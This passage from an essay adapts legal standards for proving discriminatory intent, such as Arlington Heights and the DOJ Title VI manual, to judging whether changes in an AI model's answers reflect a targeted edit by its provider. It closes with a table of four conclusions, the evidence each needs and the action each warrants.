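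The court held that an unequal effect on racial groups was not normally enough to make the refusal unconstitutional. The challengers had to show that discrimination was one of the purposes behind it. The court listed several kinds of evidence that could help, and each has a rough counterpart in a suspected edit:

- the effect of the decision, such as a shift much larger on one subject than on its controls
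- its historical background, such as earlier edits by the same company
- the sequence of events that led to it, such as a complaint from the owner the day before
- departures from the usual procedure or criteria, such as an update that skipped the normal review or contradicted the published policy
- records and statements from the time, such as minutes, instructions and test requests

The judges also described a hypothetical case that closely resembles a sudden, narrow shift. They said it would have been "a far different case" if the land had always been open to apartment buildings and the village had suddenly changed this on learning of the plan for integrated housing. But the village had reserved the land for single-family homes since 1959. Its policy on where apartments could go also predated the project, and it had applied that policy fairly consistently.

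In Village of Arlington Heights v. Metropolitan Housing Development Corp. (1977), the challengers to a village's refusal to rezone land lost because they hadn't proved a discriminatory purpose. They pointed out that the village had never asked its own planner for an opinion on the rezoning. The court found this curious, but the challengers hadn't shown what part the planner usually played in such decisions. Similarly, an unannounced update to an AI model is suspicious only if the provider normally announces updates of that kind.

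The US Department of Justice's *Title VI Legal Manual*, which explains how to investigate discrimination by organisations that receive federal money, adds a distinction from a later Supreme Court case. To discriminate intentionally, a decision-maker has to act at least partly "because of" the effect on a group, and not merely "in spite of" it. Suppose a company releases a stricter filter on violence, knowing that it will block many pages about the persecution of Uyghurs. This is a targeted edit only if blocking those pages was part of the aim. The manual does treat foresight as relevant evidence, and it notes that intent needn't involve ill will.

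The manual also warns against judging each piece of evidence separately. Its main example is a North Carolina election law that a federal appeals court struck down in 2016. The legislature had requested data on how people voted, then restricted "all—and only" the practices that African Americans used disproportionately. A lower court had examined the evidence item by item and found no discriminatory intent, but the appeals court considered the evidence together and found that the intent was discriminatory.

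That case is a good model for combining narrowness with records, but not for multiplying likelihood ratios. The appeals court used the same voting data to show both the law's unequal effect and what the legislators knew, and it considered one sequence of events under two headings. A judge can safely do this when weighing all the evidence together, but a tester who gave each heading its own likelihood ratio would count some facts twice.

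Arlington Heights also partly supports the auditors' demand for answers. Once challengers show that discrimination was part of the motive, the other side has to prove it would have made the same decision anyway. The Department of Justice notes that federal agencies may make a preliminary finding and then require an explanation. Both situations first require some evidence of purpose, and according to the manual, statistics alone will seldom provide it. Courts and agencies can also compel people to produce documents, which most people who test chatbots can't do.

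### Four conclusions and what each needs

When an edit is suspected, a tester may be able to show that a model's answers changed but not why. Forensic experts face a similar limit. A laboratory may be able to show that a fibre came from a particular coat without showing what the wearer did, and only the court decides whether the wearer committed a crime. The Forensic Science Regulator asks experts to be clear about which of these questions their findings address, a practice that would also suit testers.

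| Conclusion | Least evidence needed | Action it warrants |
|---|---|---|
| A change occurred | A difference beyond run-to-run variation that recurs in fresh conversations on another day, with the same prompts and grader | Rerun with more prompts and controls, and save the old snapshot's answers while it is still available |
| The change is narrow | A shift on prompts not used to find it, larger than on borderline control topics and than in earlier releases | Publish the measurements without a motive, and ask the provider what changed |
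| It is probably a targeted edit | Better than even odds against retraining and a general policy change combined, across reasonable priors and allowing for overlap, with some support from outside the answers | Publish the probability, the rival explanations and the provider's reply |
| Someone ordered it for a stated reason | A document from the time, or testimony confirmed by an independent source, that links the order and its reason to this change | Report who ordered it and why, and refer any suspected breach of law to a regulator |

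A single strong piece of evidence can replace several weaker ones. xAI's confirmation of the Grok instruction in February 2025 was enough to establish a targeted edit without tracking answers on the topic over time, though it did not establish who had approved the edit.

By these standards, GPT-4.1's refusals on abortion in September 2025 support only the first conclusion. The jump on Israel, which nobody has reported retesting, doesn't yet support even that. Both results justified further tests and a question to OpenAI, but neither was strong enough to report as a probable edit.
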